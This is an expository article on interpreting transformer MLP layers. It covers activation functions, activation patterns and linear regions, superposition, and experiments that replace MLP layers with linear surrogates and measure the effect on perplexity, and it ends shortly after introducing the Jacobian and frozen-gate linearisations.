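# Interpreting the non-linear layers of neural networks: activation analysis and linear approximation

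## What does an MLP layer compute, and why is it hard to read?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training sets their parameters, billions of them in the larger models, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the parameters and the intermediate values the model computes. Most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call them feed-forward layers). These layers are hard to read because of one simple non-linear function in the middle of each.

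### The transformer block

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, d is 768. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one block as

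h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that can mostly be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The running vector h is called the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so its value at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last block, one more matrix converts it into scores for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one layer contributed to a prediction.

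The MLP layer itself has a short formula:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b) + c

The matrix W_in turns the d numbers of x into a longer list, usually 4d of them, so 3,072 in the smallest GPT-2. After adding the constants b, the layer applies a non-linear function σ to each number on its own. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. W_out then maps them back to d numbers, and c is a final constant. Written neuron by neuron, the formula becomes

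MLP(x) = Σ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) uᵢ + c

where wᵢ is the i-th row of W_in and uᵢ the i-th column of W_out. So a neuron has a fixed input direction wᵢ and a fixed output direction uᵢ, and the only thing that varies from input to input is how much of uᵢ the layer adds. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, counts 8d² + 5d parameters in such a layer, about two-thirds of the block. For d = 768 that makes roughly 4.7 million.

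### What σ does

Without σ there would be little to explain. The formula would multiply out to

W_out (W_in x + b) + c = (W_out W_in) x + (W_out b + c)

which is one d-by-d matrix and one constant vector, as Balogh notes. The 3,072 neurons would drop out of the description, and an eighth of the parameters would do the same job. Stacking more layers of this sort would not help, since a product of matrices is again a matrix. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, make the same point about whole networks: with no activation function, a deep network is just a linear classifier. Whatever an MLP layer does beyond a single matrix, it does through σ. And σ is also what stops anyone from multiplying the two matrices together and inspecting the result.

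The original transformer used ReLU (rectified linear unit): ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A negative input gives zero, and a positive input passes through unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel derived by making the choice between passing the input and zeroing it random. The neuron multiplies its input z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The average result is GELU(z) = zΦ(z). This is almost exactly ReLU for large positive or negative z but differs near zero, where GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) is about −0.16. The GELU curve has no straight segments, so there is no range of inputs over which the neuron is completely off or exactly linear. Swish, also called SiLU, replaces Φ with the logistic function and has much the same shape.

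Many newer models use a gated MLP instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, of which the best known is SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = W_out (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through Swish, and multiplies the two. This needs three matrices where the older layer has two, so Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. The comparison used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct token. Lower is better, and a model that guesses evenly among 50 tokens has a perplexity of 50. On held-out text, the logarithm of perplexity was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A bilinear layer, which multiplies the two weighted sums without Swish or ReLU,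 reached 1.648, so the product alone is a useful non-linearity.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Developers adopted SwiGLU anyway, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use it. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, also use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs.

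### Two neurons that compute an absolute value

The smallest network that shows what σ buys has one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) chose the absolute value function for their experiments because it has a simple ReLU solution. When they trained a network with six hidden neurons to output the absolute values of three inputs, it learned one "positive side" and one "negative side" neuron for each input.

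| Input x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | y = x |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | y = x |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | y = −x |

The neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each linear where they are active, but no straight line matches their sum, |x|. A line that equals 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1 must be flat, so it also equals 1 at x = 0, where |x| is 0. Deleting the two ReLUs does not approximate |x| either, because it leaves x + (−x), which is zero everywhere.

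The table illustrates activation patterns and linear regions, two ideas that come up often in this field. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) writes it as a string of ones and zeros, one for each neuron. In the table, the pattern is (1, 0) for positive x and (0, 1) for negative x. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern, and within it the network follows a single linear rule. The |x| network has two regions larger than a single point, and they meet at zero.

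A full ReLU layer works the same way. Let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on at x and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then

MLP(x) = W_out D(x) (W_in x + b) + c

*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes a deep ReLU network in this form, with one such matrix per layer, and observes that the whole function becomes linear once those matrices are fixed. For the |x| network, W_in holds the weights 1 and −1, and W_out holds 1 and 1. At x = 3, D(x) keeps only the first neuron, and the product W_out D(x) W_in is 1. At x = −2, it keeps only the second, and the product is −1. Regions meet where some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero, so every region is convex with flat sides. A layer with m neurons has at most 2ᵐ patterns, which is too many to list when m = 3,072.

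Papers define "linear region" differently, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces several inconsistencies in the literature to this. In the stricter usage, inputs in an "activation region" share one activation pattern, and inputs in a "linear region" share one linear function. One linear region can contain several activation regions, for example when a whole layer is off and many patterns lead to the same constant output. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are still very similar in general.

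This carries over only partly to the functions that current models use. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows that with GELU the pair of neurons gives x·erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function. This is 2.99 at x = 3, close to the true absolute value, but only 0.68 at x = 1. The corner at zero becomes a smooth bend, and somebody has to choose the cut-off between "on" and "off". Gating changes more. If a gated neuron uses ReLU as its gate and both its weights equal 1, its activation is x² when it is on. So a gated layer can keep the same activation pattern and still not be linear. To get a linear rule, one has to freeze the values of the gates, not only their signs.

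### Why neurons are special, and why many are unreadable anyway

A vector can be described in many coordinate systems, and in most parts of a transformer no system is better than another. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that connects to it to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 17th, to mean anything.

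The hidden vector of an MLP layer is different, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. At x = 1 the two weighted sums in the |x| network are (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0), and the output is 1. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate it back afterwards, the network outputs 0 for every input. At x = 1, for example, the rotation takes (1, −1) to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the reverse rotation restores (1, −1), which sums to 0. Researchers call a coordinate system that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates.

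A privileged basis makes it plausible that single neurons stand for single concepts, but doesn't guarantee it. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions a vision neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such neurons are polysemantic, and the paper reports that they seem especially common in language models.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature then shows up faintly as interference in the others. If features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm, and σ can filter out some of what remains. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models that a network can also compute in superposition. They trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Computing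 each absolute value separately takes two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 inputs. When the inputs were rarely non-zero, the trained networks handled more features than they had neurons, with many neurons serving several features at once. A typical neuron had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for one or more others, so its strongest activations looked as if they came from a single feature, while its weaker ones looked mixed. Researchers had already seen the same pattern in the neurons of language models.

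That resemblance is suggestive, but superposition in large models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and cite work in which neurons become polysemantic even though there are enough for every feature to have its own. In the same survey, they note recent findings that the wide hidden layer of an MLP is more interpretable as it stands than the field had assumed.

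### Why attention came first

Early work on reverse-engineering transformers left out the MLP layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied attention-only models with at most two layers. An attention layer also has a non-linear step, but that step only determines how much each position takes from the others. If those proportions are held fixed, the rest is matrix multiplication. The researchers could therefore expand a whole model into a sum of paths from input token to output score and examine the paths one at a time.

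The expansion stops at an MLP layer because GELU is applied between its two matrices. The team still had to find out what individual neurons represent, and had made little progress except with neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The next year, their follow-up paper *Softmax Linear Units* called the failure to understand MLP layers a major blocker. It compared a network to a compiled program in which the parameters are the code and the activations are the variables, and a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables hold. Elhage and colleagues tried changing the architecture instead. With a different activation function, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, but they also found signs that the new function made other features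 harder to find.

### Reading activations or approximating the layer

Research on MLP layers has since gone in two directions. One is to accept the non-linear function and study which units are active on which inputs, and what happens downstream when they are. The units may be neurons or features learned by an auxiliary model, such as a transcoder, which imitates the MLP layer using only a few active units at a time. A common test is ablation, setting a unit's activation to zero or to its average and measuring what changes. Ablating the first neuron of the |x| network leaves every negative input correct and sends every positive one to zero, which shows that the neuron handles positive inputs. Results are rarely this clear in a real layer with thousands of polysemantic neurons.

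The other approach is to replace the layer with a linear map, which can be read as a single matrix. A global approximation uses the same map for all inputs. For example, *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) records an MLP layer's inputs and outputs over a body of text and uses least squares to find the matrix and constant that best fit them. The fit is scored by the variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variation of the output around its mean. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean output.

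Even for a network of two neurons, how well a line fits depends on the data. If the inputs to the |x| network are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat, at 0.5, and explains none of the variance. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 3, the best line is about 0.69x + 0.56 and explains 82% of it. A line can explain much of the variance just because most of the inputs fall on one side of the bend, and it may be badly wrong on the other side. At x = −1, for example, the second line gives −0.13, but the true value is 1.

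A local approximation uses a different map for each input. The standard tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs at one point. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian equals W_out D(x) W_in, and with the right constant added, it reproduces the layer exactly throughout the linear region around x. In the |x| network, the Jacobian is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The approximation holds only within that region, and the matrix doesn't show why the input landed there. Explaining that requires going back to the activation pattern and asking why those neurons were on, so the local linear map and the study of activations complement each other.

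Variance explained measures only how well an approximation matches the layer's output. To test how the approximation affects the model's predictions, researchers substitute it for the original layer, run the whole network, and report the rise in perplexity or the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over tokens, weighted by p, where p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. These measures can disagree with variance explained because a large error in the layer's output is harmless if it lies in a direction that no later computation depends on, while a small error can do harm if it changes which of two likely tokens the model favors.

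## How much of a trained MLP layer can one linear map reproduce?

The least-squares fit of a linear map to an MLP layer has an exact solution. If x and y are the layer's recorded inputs and outputs, the best matrix A and constant vector k are

A = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹

k = ȳ − A x̄

Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs, Cov(y, x) is the covariance matrix between outputs and inputs, and a bar means an average. The map Ax + k is the layer's linear surrogate. R² is the fraction of variance the surrogate explains on token positions left out of the fit. Whipp calls this the layer's linear recoverability.

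These formulas give the two lines already fitted to |x|. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 3, it has mean 1 and variance 4/3, |x| has mean 1.25, and their covariance is 11/12. The slope is then (11/12)/(4/3) = 0.6875 and the intercept is 1.25 − 0.6875 = 0.5625. Between −1 and 1, the two halves of the V cancel, so the covariance is zero and the line is flat. R² is 0.82 on the first range and 0 on the second, so it depends on the data as well as the layer. It can even be negative, as when the line from the wider range is tested on inputs between −1 and 1. Its R² there is −1.94, because it predicts |x| much worse than the constant 0.5 does.

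Deleting σ and multiplying the two weight matrices does not give the surrogate. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best linear fit for inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution. Their formulas imply

A = W_out diag(E[σ′(zᵢ)]) W_in

where zᵢ is the weighted sum entering neuron i and E is the average over inputs. For ReLU, the slope σ′ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so its average is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is on. The surrogate keeps every neuron and scales it by that fraction. If the inputs to the |x| network are centred on zero, each neuron is on half the time, and their contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel. (A is also the average of the layer's Jacobians, which is why it says nothing about how they vary between inputs.) Real activations aren't Gaussian, so Whipp and Balogh both estimate the surrogate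 from recorded tokens instead.

### Scores for 36 layers

Whipp fitted a surrogate to every MLP layer of three small models, using about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for each layer. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m use GELU, and llama-160m uses SwiGLU. All three have 12 blocks, numbered from 0, and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
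| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Linearity follows no general trend with depth, and neighbouring layers can differ a lot. The two GELU models have nearly opposite profiles, so GELU cannot be what makes a layer linear. GPT-2 is very linear at blocks 1 and 2 and very non-linear from block 5 to block 9, while Pythia's score is lowest at block 1 and rises through the second half of the network.

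This comparison cannot establish Whipp's conclusion that linear recoverability is learned and not architectural, because the two models differ in architecture. GPT-2 runs attention first and then the MLP, whereas Pythia runs them in parallel on the same input, and the models also encode token positions differently. Balogh suspects that the parallel layout forces Pythia's MLPs to do more non-linear computation. Separating the effect of training from that of architecture would require training one architecture several times and comparing the profiles, which neither author did.

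The profiles are similar on other kinds of English text. When Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the new profiles had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with the Wikipedia ones. Individual scores are less stable. GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 in five-fold cross-validation.

A linear surrogate can also have a high R² while predicting many output coordinates poorly, because R² weights each coordinate by its variance. For GPT-2's block 2, the overall R² is 0.996, but the median across output coordinates is only 0.16. Nearly all of the layer's variance lies along a single direction, which the surrogate predicts very well, and a surrogate restricted to one output direction keeps at least 90% of the overall score. Pythia's block 0 has a lower overall R², 0.92, but it behaves like a linear map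 in most of its outputs, with a median of 0.89. Its surrogate needs 376 directions to keep 90% of the overall score.

The exact formula matters because gradient descent converges slowly on this problem. Training a linear layer for 3,000 steps gave an R² of 0.25 on GPT-2's block 1, where the exact solution scores 0.95. Stopping there would make one of the most linear layers in the survey look like one of the least linear. The inputs have about 3 × 10⁷ times more variance in some directions than in others, so a step size small enough to be stable in the high-variance directions makes almost no progress in the low-variance ones. Whipp estimates that convergence takes about 50,000 steps.

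### What the linear map leaves over

Adding products of input coordinates turns the linear approximation into a quadratic one, which works well on an easy problem. Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and quadratic functions explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. Even the linear approximation captured what the network relied on. When they removed from the images the ten directions (out of 784) that the linear map uses, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, although a person could still read the digits.

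They left transformers to future work, and the amount of computation required is one obstacle. A 784-pixel image has 307,720 different squares and pairwise products of pixel values, so their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Even for MNIST, they had to finish the quadratic fit by gradient descent.

Whipp tried a much smaller quadratic term on the transformer layers, keeping the surrogate fixed and adding 16 products, each of two weighted sums of the input. The median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain did not correlate with how much the surrogate had left unexplained, and the SwiGLU layers, which are built from products, did no better than the GELU layers. But 16 products are very few compared with the 3,072 that a single SwiGLU layer in llama-160m computes. The experiment makes it unlikely that a few products account for the remainder, but a quadratic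 function with many terms might still fit it.

Higher-degree polynomials did little better in GPT-2 Small, the same 12-block model. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the surrogate's error on the 10% of tokens where that error was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6% of the error's variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Fitting separate polynomials to clusters of these tokens helped only for paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic explained 45% of the variance.

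Balogh takes this as evidence that the remainder comes from neurons switching on and off, which smooth functions fit badly. That may be right, but the test has a gap. To keep the number of terms manageable, the polynomials used only the 50 input directions with the most variance, out of 768. If the error depends on the other 718, no polynomial in those 50 will predict it, however smooth the true function is. (A model trained from scratch with bilinear layers avoids the problem, since its layers are quadratic by construction.)

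### What a linear swap costs

Balogh replaced one MLP layer at a time with a surrogate in six models and measured the effect on each model's predictions. Balogh fitted each surrogate to 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, with a small penalty on large weights to keep the fit stable. The results below are increases in perplexity on other tokens from the same corpus.

| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
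|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | +0.38% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513% (layer 0) |

In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 MLP layers with a linear map raises perplexity only slightly. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing a middle layer raises perplexity by less than 4%, but replacing layer 0 multiplies it by six. The smallest increases among the layers tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B were 8.6% and 7.4%, which contradicts Balogh's claim that every model has middle layers with increases under 4%.

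Whether a 2% rise in perplexity is small depends on how much perplexity would rise without the layer. In the later paper, Balogh found that deleting the last MLP of GPT-2 Small without replacing it raises perplexity by 16.9%. A transformer can evidently lose a whole MLP layer with only a moderate rise in perplexity, so a surrogate may do little damage partly because the layer contributed little.

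A comparison in a larger model suggests this isn't the full explanation. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) replaced the entire last block of Mistral 7B, including its attention layer, with a linear map, which raised perplexity by 1.71 points. Deleting only that block's MLP raised it by 3.05 points. The linear map therefore preserved useful computation that deletion would have lost.

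### Using the surrogate for some positions only

A surrogate need not handle every token. For each layer, Balogh trained a gate, a logistic classifier with as few as d + 1 parameters, that sends each position either to the surrogate or to the full MLP. The training labels marked a position as safe for the surrogate if its δ, the rise in the model's loss when the surrogate takes over there, was in the lower half. In GPT-2 Medium, the gates sent 25–56% of positions through the surrogate. Perplexity rose by less than 1% per layer, except at 4 of the 23 layers tested, where it fell very slightly.

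The gates are poor classifiers, though. Given one safe and one unsafe position, they pick out the safe one 54–61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This does little harm because few positions matter. At layer 12 the median δ is 0.003, while the 95th percentile is 0.45. A random gate would benefit from this too. If replacing a layer everywhere degrades performance by 2%, then using the surrogate at a random 40% of positions should degrade it by roughly 0.8%. The small degradation under gating is therefore mostly due to the layers, with a modest contribution from the gate.

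A fixed list of words that need non-linear processing would be useless on new text. The gate's direction correlated with whether a token was a function word such as "the" or "of", which at first suggested a simple rule. To check this, Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the full MLP at layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles. In other Wikipedia articles, 149 of them appeared often enough to test. Only 47 of those still met the threshold, and for another 40 the surrogate did better than the MLP. The correlation between a token's average δ in the two sets was 0.04, and with a corpus of fiction it was −0.06.

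Balogh concludes that context determines whether a token needs the full MLP. A gate given only what earlier layers had added to the token's vector matched the full gate, but it scored only slightly higher than a gate given only the token. The scores were 0.575 and 0.568 at layer 12, and 0.605 and 0.567 at the last layer. The word lists clearly fail to predict when the full MLP is needed, and what does predict it is still mostly unknown.

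### Was the non-linearity harmful?

Balogh goes further and calls the non-linear MLPs in the middle of GPT-2 Medium "actively harmful". The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with fixed surrogates, then trained the rest of the model for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text. The resulting model's perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text was 10.2% lower than the original model's.

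The original model had not had this extra training, however. With ordinary fine-tuning and all its MLPs in place, it improved by 14.8%, compared with 13.5% for the linearised model after continued training. If the non-linear layers were harmful, one would expect the linearised model to have improved more.

One version did beat the control. Balogh added trained gates to the linearised model to blend the surrogate with the full MLP in each of the four layers, which gave an improvement of 17.3%. But this version restores the non-linear MLPs and also has a linear path and a gate that the original lacks. The result suggests that a layer can benefit from having both paths, though it comes from one model and doesn't show that removing the non-linearity helps.

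Whipp had the same confound and controlled for it more directly. GPT-2 with a linear layer in place of its block 1 MLP had a perplexity 6.9 points lower than the unmodified model after 200 training steps on that layer alone. Giving the original MLP the same 200 steps lowered perplexity by 20.7 points.

The linearised GPT-2 Medium also did poorly on text from outside Wikipedia. On LAMBADA, a test set of passages from fiction, its final perplexity was 38.6% above the original model's. Most of that increase must have come from the surrogates, because it was already 36.7% before any fine-tuning, compared with 17.9% on Wikipedia. The surrogates were fitted only to Wikipedia activations and, like the line for |x|, may be wrong outside the range of that data. Balogh instead blames the fine-tuning, which specialised the model on Wikipedia.

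### Why a poor fit can be cheap and a good fit expensive

The layers with the highest R² are often not the least damaging to replace. In llama-160m, block 0 has an R² of 0.96, yet replacing it with a linear map raises perplexity by 76 points from a base of 41. Block 3 has an R² of 0.98, and replacing it adds 40 points. In TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, Whipp found linear surrogates that explained only 4–7% of the variance in the two layers tested. Swapping them in raised perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of about 20, which is not negligible but is surprisingly little for such a poor fit.

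Part of the explanation is that the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Salfati tested this by keeping only the 8 highest-variance directions, out of 768, in GPT-2's residual stream. They hold about 95% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. In a smaller example, replacing the output of Mistral's last MLP with its average must give a smaller squared error than replacing it with zero, at least on the data used to compute the average. But using the average raised perplexity by 4.51 points, compared with 3.05 for zero.

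A surrogate replaces only what the layer adds to the residual stream, and the rest of the stream passes through unchanged. Suppose the layer's output is a tenth as long as the stream vector, and the surrogate explains half the output's variance. The typical error is then about 0.1 × √0.5, or 7% of the stream vector's length. If later layers are insensitive to the error's direction, the model's output will barely change.

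The same arithmetic explains an earlier result that made transformers look almost completely linear. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a linear map predicts the residual stream after a block from the stream before it, and reported scores of about 0.99. Most of that score comes from the stream that the block passes along unchanged. If a block adds a completely unpredictable update with 1% of the stream's variance, copying the old stream still scores 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the stream and scored only the update, linearity dropped considerably, and they noted that each block's contribution is small. Later work has reported the two measurements separately, as *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) does for models that handle images as well as text.

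The 0.99 from 2024 and Whipp's 0.22 for a GPT-2 layer do not contradict each other, because the 0.99 mainly reflects how little one block changes the residual stream, while the 0.22 concerns only the output of one MLP.

### Replacing several layers together

Nearly all the performance losses reported so far come from changing one layer and leaving the others intact, so the later layers still receive something close to their usual input. Replacing many layers at once can do more damage than the single-layer results suggest. In Balogh's results for GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 raises perplexity by at most about 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing all twelve layers would raise perplexity by at most 1.025¹² − 1, or about 34%. The actual increase was 246%, and it was still 72% after 300 steps of fine-tuning.

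Balogh replaced one layer at a time, with 50 steps of fine-tuning after each swap, and could replace five layers before perplexity rose above the original model's. The original again had no fine-tuning, so the comparison favors the modified model. From the sixth layer on, perplexity rose with every swap, and after twelve it was again 72% above the original.

Salfati found something similar with whole blocks. After five replacements in sequence, R² had dropped from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity had risen by 151 points. This happens because each surrogate's error stays in the residual stream and adds to the errors of the others. Each swap also changes the inputs to later layers, so a surrogate fitted to the original model's activations receives inputs that differ from the ones it was fitted to.

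Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Puzzle* how NVIDIA compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 51 billion parameters for practical use. For every MLP layer, they considered nine options: the original, six narrower versions, a linear layer, and no layer. They trained each replacement separately on the original model's activations and scored it by swapping it into the original model with all other layers unchanged. They then used a search to pick the combination with the best total score for the hardware.

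This procedure cannot account for how the replacements affect one another, and Bercovich and colleagues warn that errors may compound. They therefore trained the assembled model on 45 billion tokens, which raised its average score on two benchmarks from 82.6 to 85.1, against 85.5 for the original. This shows that joint training can recover much of the lost performance, but we can't infer how many linear layers a model can tolerate, because the final model mixes all kinds of replacement.

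One map can also approximate the combined effect of several blocks, which avoids interference between separate surrogates. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) finds consecutive blocks that together change the residual stream very little, deletes them, and applies a single matrix to the output of the last MLP before the gap. With a quarter of the model removed this way, Llama 2 7B kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score without retraining.

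The average hides large differences between tests. Accuracy fell only from 46.8 to 46.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but from 41.6 to 25.2 on CHID, a test of Chinese idioms. When Shopkhoev and colleagues removed larger parts of the model, they had to retrain it to recover performance. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) reports higher average accuracy from fitting a separate correction, with a constant term, at each deleted block, so one matrix for the whole run of blocks is not always the best linear replacement.

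### Larger and newer models

The compression experiments reach 70 billion parameters, but they replace whole blocks or mix linear layers with other substitutes. The evidence on individual MLP layers comes from much smaller models. Balogh tested only two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and neither family uses gated MLPs. Whipp's full survey only covers models up to about 160 million parameters. Both relied mainly on Wikipedia, and neither tested code or languages other than English.

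The only evidence about larger gated models comes from two layers of TinyLlama, and it suggests that these models' MLP layers are hard to approximate linearly. The two layers scored 0.04 and 0.07, far below any in the table of 36 layers, and for the median output coordinate the surrogate did worse than a constant. Whipp treats the result as a rough indication, but it is a good reason to measure an MLP layer of a current model before reading it as a single matrix.

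## What does a linear description of a single input get right?

Balogh and Whipp used one matrix for all inputs. A matrix for a single input can be much more accurate, and in a ReLU network it is exact. It stays exact throughout that input's linear region but not outside it. For example, the |x| network's rule for positive x gives −2 at x = −2, where the network outputs 2.

In a layer with thousands of neurons, the local matrix usually changes little from one region to the next. When an input crosses the boundary of neuron i, the matrix gains or loses only uᵢwᵢᵀ, the outer product of that neuron's output and input directions. The |x| network is an exception because it has only two neurons and both switch at zero, so its slope jumps from −1 to 1.

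### Regions as the unit of description

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed describing networks in terms of these flat-sided regions, or polytopes. The paper challenged the common idea that a feature is a direction. Doubling a hidden vector in a linear network would double everything downstream without changing the vector's meaning, but in a non-linear network it can switch later neurons on or off. In one experiment, scaling up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar changed an image classifier's answer to cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over some range, and the paper suggests that this range ends at region boundaries.

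The obstacle is the number of regions. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, a layer with n inputs and m neurons whose boundaries lie in general position has

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. Three neurons with two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than the eight conceivable patterns. A ReLU layer the size of GPT-2 Small's, with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, would have about 10⁷⁴⁸. No collection of text could visit more than a vanishing fraction of them.

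Depth adds fewer regions than one might expect. The same paper examined two-dimensional slices through the input space of small digit classifiers and found that the number of regions was roughly half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 regions for 60 neurons. Training barely changed this number. But the count grows very fast with the number of input dimensions. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates it by sampling because counting every region takes too much computation. A single region is much easier to describe, and *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) does so with a list of linear inequalities, two for each hidden neuron.

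Black and colleagues handled the number of regions by grouping them. They gave each region a binary code, its activation pattern over one or more layers, and measured the distance between two regions as the number of neurons on which their codes differ. This let them test three predictions, with mixed results.

They expected a group of nearby regions to have one meaning even where single neurons have several. Clustering the codes of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers (with GELU neurons counted as on or off) produced sensible groups, such as "http" with "https", or various terms for patients in medical trials. However, directions extracted from the activations by a standard matrix factorisation also had mostly consistent meanings. These directions seem to keep their meaning across many regions, which weakens the case for replacing them.

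They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This held for a trained image classifier but not an untrained one. The difference was small but grew towards the output.

The last prediction, that scaling a hidden vector would change the classifier's answer where boundaries are dense, had the weakest support. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the vector and zero, but when the researchers enlarged the vector, the answer often changed in places with few boundaries. So counting boundaries is not a reliable way to tell how far a local map can be trusted. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gains justify giving up directions that hold everywhere.

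### The Jacobian and the frozen gate

With GELU or SiLU, no linear rule is exact over a whole region, so there are two natural candidates for the linear map at an input. They are easy to confuse because both are sometimes called local linearisation.

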